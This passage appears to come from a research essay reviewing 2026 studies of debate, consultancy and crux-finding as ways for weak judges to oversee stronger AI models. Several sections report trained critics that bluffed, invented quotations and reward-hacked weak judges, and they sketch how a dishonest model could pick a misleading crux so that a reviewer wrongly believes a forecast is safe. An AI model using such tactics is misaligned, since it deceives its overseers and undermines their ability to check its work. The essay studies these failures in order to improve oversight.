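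A conclusion that depends on a single crux has a ρ of 1, the lowest possible. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4. A proof that needs all ten of its steps to be right has a ρ of 10, so a 5% chance of error in each step could mean a 50% chance that the proof fails. The judge can't distinguish a correct argument with a high ρ from a false one, so the rules reject both. For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs instead.

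They proved a theorem but have not tested it on language models. The theorem's upper bound on the estimator's work grows more than eightfold with each extra claim per round, so the method suits arguments that break into a few parts at a time. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability differently. Three of the current authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version is from July 2026.

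### How well debate works with weak judges

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested debates between people, with a judge who could see little of the text they were arguing about. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews that experiment and two later ones with model judges. In all three, judges were more accurate with debate than with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

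But an expert that has read a document the judge can't see is different from one that reasons better than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the second kind with programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was right. The judge's F1 was 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than without one in three of five pairings of models, and the critic made no measurable difference in the other two.

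The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one pairing where the critic didn't help, the judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. It had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it started summarizing the critic's opinion instead.

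In the successful pairings, the critic's first statement produced the whole gain. Judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. This doesn't fit the idea that a debate gradually closes in on a crux. However, these debates had only two rounds of speeches, too few for a long search.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people as well as models. Participants judged statements about unfamiliar scientific topics before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The debate group started below 50%, so some of its improvement may have come from people who guessed wrong at first and then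 guessed again.

Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

Debate may be more useful for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker judge. When the model only had to convince the judge, it learned to fool the judge, and its solutions got worse. When the researchers also trained a critic to argue against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers.

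### Consultants who can change their answers

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to use cruxes for oversight. It argues that debate rewards models for being persuasive, so it proposes a cooperative method based partly on double crux. Two models, the consultants, look for the right answer together, and a weaker model judges the result.

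The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, three very difficult tests. One pair of consultants was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Jiang and colleagues kept the 620 cases in which exactly one consultant started with the right answer.

1. Each consultant answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. Each reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every conflict between them, and says who has the stronger argument on each.
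3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree or have had five turns.
5. The judge reads their latest answers and reasoning and chooses a final answer.

The researchers compared this with a debate, in which the consultants had to defend their first answers for five rounds. They also tried double consultancy, in which each consultant argued for its answer over five turns without seeing the other's arguments. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Three tests, two pairs of consultants and two judges made 12 conditions.

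| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. However, debate was a weak baseline. One of the two answers was always right, so guessing at random would have scored 50%. Double consultancy is a better comparison, and it beat disagreement resolution with the pair GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Disagreement resolution's average lead of five points over double consultancy comes entirely from the other pair of models.

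### What the judge had left to decide

The method relies on the idea that a weak judge can settle a narrow question more easily than a broad one. But the judges rarely had a narrow question to settle. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the consultants agreed by the end in 607 of 619 completed cases, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of them. It had to settle a remaining disagreement in only 12 cases. A program that copied the agreed answer would have done almost as well as the judge.

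Jiang and colleagues recognize that the result depends mainly on the consultants, so it matters whether the consultants' discussion was better than trusting one of them. Always choosing the stronger consultant's first answer would have been right in 64.6% of cases, slightly more than the 62.1% for disagreement resolution, but this requires knowing in advance which consultant is stronger.

In a fairer test in the appendix, the researchers removed cases until each consultant was right about half the time, so that always trusting the same one would score about 50%. Disagreement resolution averaged 58.8% across the 12 conditions, compared with 42.4% for debate. The method therefore seems to do more than favor the stronger model. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, where it scored only 34–36%. One consultant had started with the right answer to every question,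 and the discussion more often led that consultant to abandon it than led the other to adopt it.

We still can't tell whether looking for cruxes produced the benefit. Unlike debaters, the consultants listed their conflicts, but they could also change their answers and were told to cooperate. The appendix reports tests of other variations, such as choosing the most persuasive of several arguments or telling a consultant to be more or less agreeable, which made little difference. It doesn't include a version in which the consultants cooperate and can change their answers but don't list conflicts. If that version also scored about 62%, the list would be unnecessary.

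The prompt also calls for a list of every conflict rather than a crux in CFAR's sense, since the consultants don't have to say which conflict would change their answer. The published judge prompt has a place for each consultant's answer and reasoning but none for the conflicts.

In one published example, two models had to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once, and identify the correct intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, which is correct because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6 and reached 24 with 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. The crux is whether a solution has to use all four numbers.

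On the first turn, the consultants persuaded each other and swapped answers. On the second turn, they swapped back. On the third, GPT-4o changed to 3/7 again and Claude kept 3/7, so they agreed. Claude did not list the use of all four numbers as a conflict until that last turn, when GPT-4o was already changing its answer. If GPT-4o had kept its answer on the first turn, they would have agreed on the wrong answer.

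In the debate about the same puzzle, Claude pointed out in the fourth round that GPT-4o's method used only three numbers, and the judge gave this as a reason for its verdict. So in this example, debate isolated the crux for the judge, but disagreement resolution didn't. One example can't show how often this happens, but researchers could measure it by having people read the transcripts.

The method's advantage over debate also depends on the judge being weak. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it was 6.3 points ahead of debate on average with the weakest judge for each test, but 3.7 and 2.8 points behind with the two stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn more from the conflict itself. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than all of these, so we don't know which method would work better with them.

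Two conditions of the experiment may not hold when oversight matters most. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honest, and say that both their method and debate are vulnerable to dishonest ones. They also left out questions on which both consultants started with the same wrong answer. If both of the council's forecasts overlook a planned bypass, the models won't disagree about it, so the clerk won't hear about it.

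Agreement after a discussion is also weaker evidence than agreement between people or models who worked alone. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that models' answers become more alike as they read the same discussion. Agreement among several models at the end may therefore be little stronger as evidence than one model's answer.

### Showing a reviewer where a model's answers differ

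Most people who use a model get one answer, rather than an argument between two consultants, and must decide whether to accept it. Comparing many of the model's answers, as Reber and colleagues do, could show them which questions to check. A patient could take those questions to a doctor before accepting a diagnosis, and a researcher could check them before accepting a change to a program.

If the council generated ten forecasts and seven assumed that the car park had room, the clerk would know to count the spaces. But no reviewer in Reber and colleagues' study used a list of such questions to make a decision, so we don't know whether one would help people catch more mistakes. Reviewers could also waste time checking minor details on the list.

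The nearest evidence comes from a 2022 experiment, described in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), in which people looked for problems in summaries. Those who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who didn't, so directing people's attention can help. Unlike a critique, though, a list of differences shows only where the model is inconsistent, not that something is wrong.

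A direct test would give reviewers a mixture of right and wrong answers. Some reviewers would see the questions on which the model's answers differed most, and others would see the same number of questions chosen at random from the model's reasoning. If the first group didn't catch more wrong answers than the second, it would not be worth generating so many responses to find those questions.

A short list could also mislead a reviewer into thinking the answer is safe when the model has made the same mistake every time.

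### What a bad crux does to the judge's attention

If a model chooses the wrong crux, the clerk can end up worse informed than with no crux at all. Suppose the clerk thinks there is a 20% chance that a forecast contains a mistake, which could be in any one of ten steps. The clerk has time to check one step and finds it correct. The table shows the chance that the forecast still contains a mistake.

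| How the step was really chosen | Chance of a remaining mistake |
|---|---|
| By a model that picks the faulty step 90% of the time | 2.4% |
| At random | 18.4% |
| By a model that always avoids the faulty step | 20% |

If the clerk trusts the model and the model is dishonest, the clerk will believe that the risk is 2.4% when it is still 20%. The check was accurate, so the clerk has no reason to suspect anything. An honest model that is bad at finding cruxes does nearly as much harm, because its choice is little better than random.

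Some evidence suggests that experts do mislead judges this way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that in the 2023 experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. A consultant can do that without saying anything false, by talking about something else.

Models can learn similar tactics from training. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained often pointed out steps that a solution had skipped, but they also complained about trivial ambiguities in the problem's wording. With a weaker judge, which was easily swayed, they bluffed, invented quotations from the solution, and claimed that the other model had misread the question.

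Telling the critic to be honest didn't prevent this. A critic told to confirm correct solutions and criticize only important flaws ended up behaving just like one told to make the strongest case against every solution, because both were rewarded for winning. A model rewarded when a judge accepts its choice of crux could likewise learn to choose whatever the judge finds convincing.

### Safeguards that researchers have tested

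Researchers have tested several protections in debates, though not on models asked to name a crux. The simplest is a word limit. Without one, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words largely prevented this, but a subtle flaw may take more than that to explain.

Letting the other side reply also helped in some cases. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by not letting it reason at length, adding a rebuttal to the critic restored the trained model's accuracy to almost what it was with a normal judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttal made no difference with a normal judge. The replies were often aggressive, with accusations and words in capitals, so they may not have helped by clarifying the dispute.

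When Kenton and colleagues asked for numbered steps, which might seem to make flaws easier to locate, accuracy peaked at a lower level during training than without the steps and then fell quickly.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and the judge before relying on them. The critic should be better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers to the kind of question they will face, and the judge should check the critic's claims. The council could run these tests on forecasts for towns that have already closed a street. A better model won't solve the problem if the clerk accepts whatever crux it proposes.

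Using several judges is another option. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes, weighting some more than others, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. None of their methods of combining model judges improved accuracy significantly. When a panel of similar judges discussed a question, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority. In panels of different judges, the opposite happened. This is another reason for the council to use different models as judges, and it should record their answers before they see each other's.

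Most of these experiments measure only whether the judge reaches the right verdict, and a judge can reject a bad forecast for a bad reason. Recchia and colleagues therefore collected long solutions to difficult questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that each solution was correct or marked its mistakes. Researchers could give a model one correct and one flawed solution to the same question, ask for the crux, and see how often it chooses the step the experts marked. They could also give it two correct solutions that differ only in method, to see whether it invents a crux.
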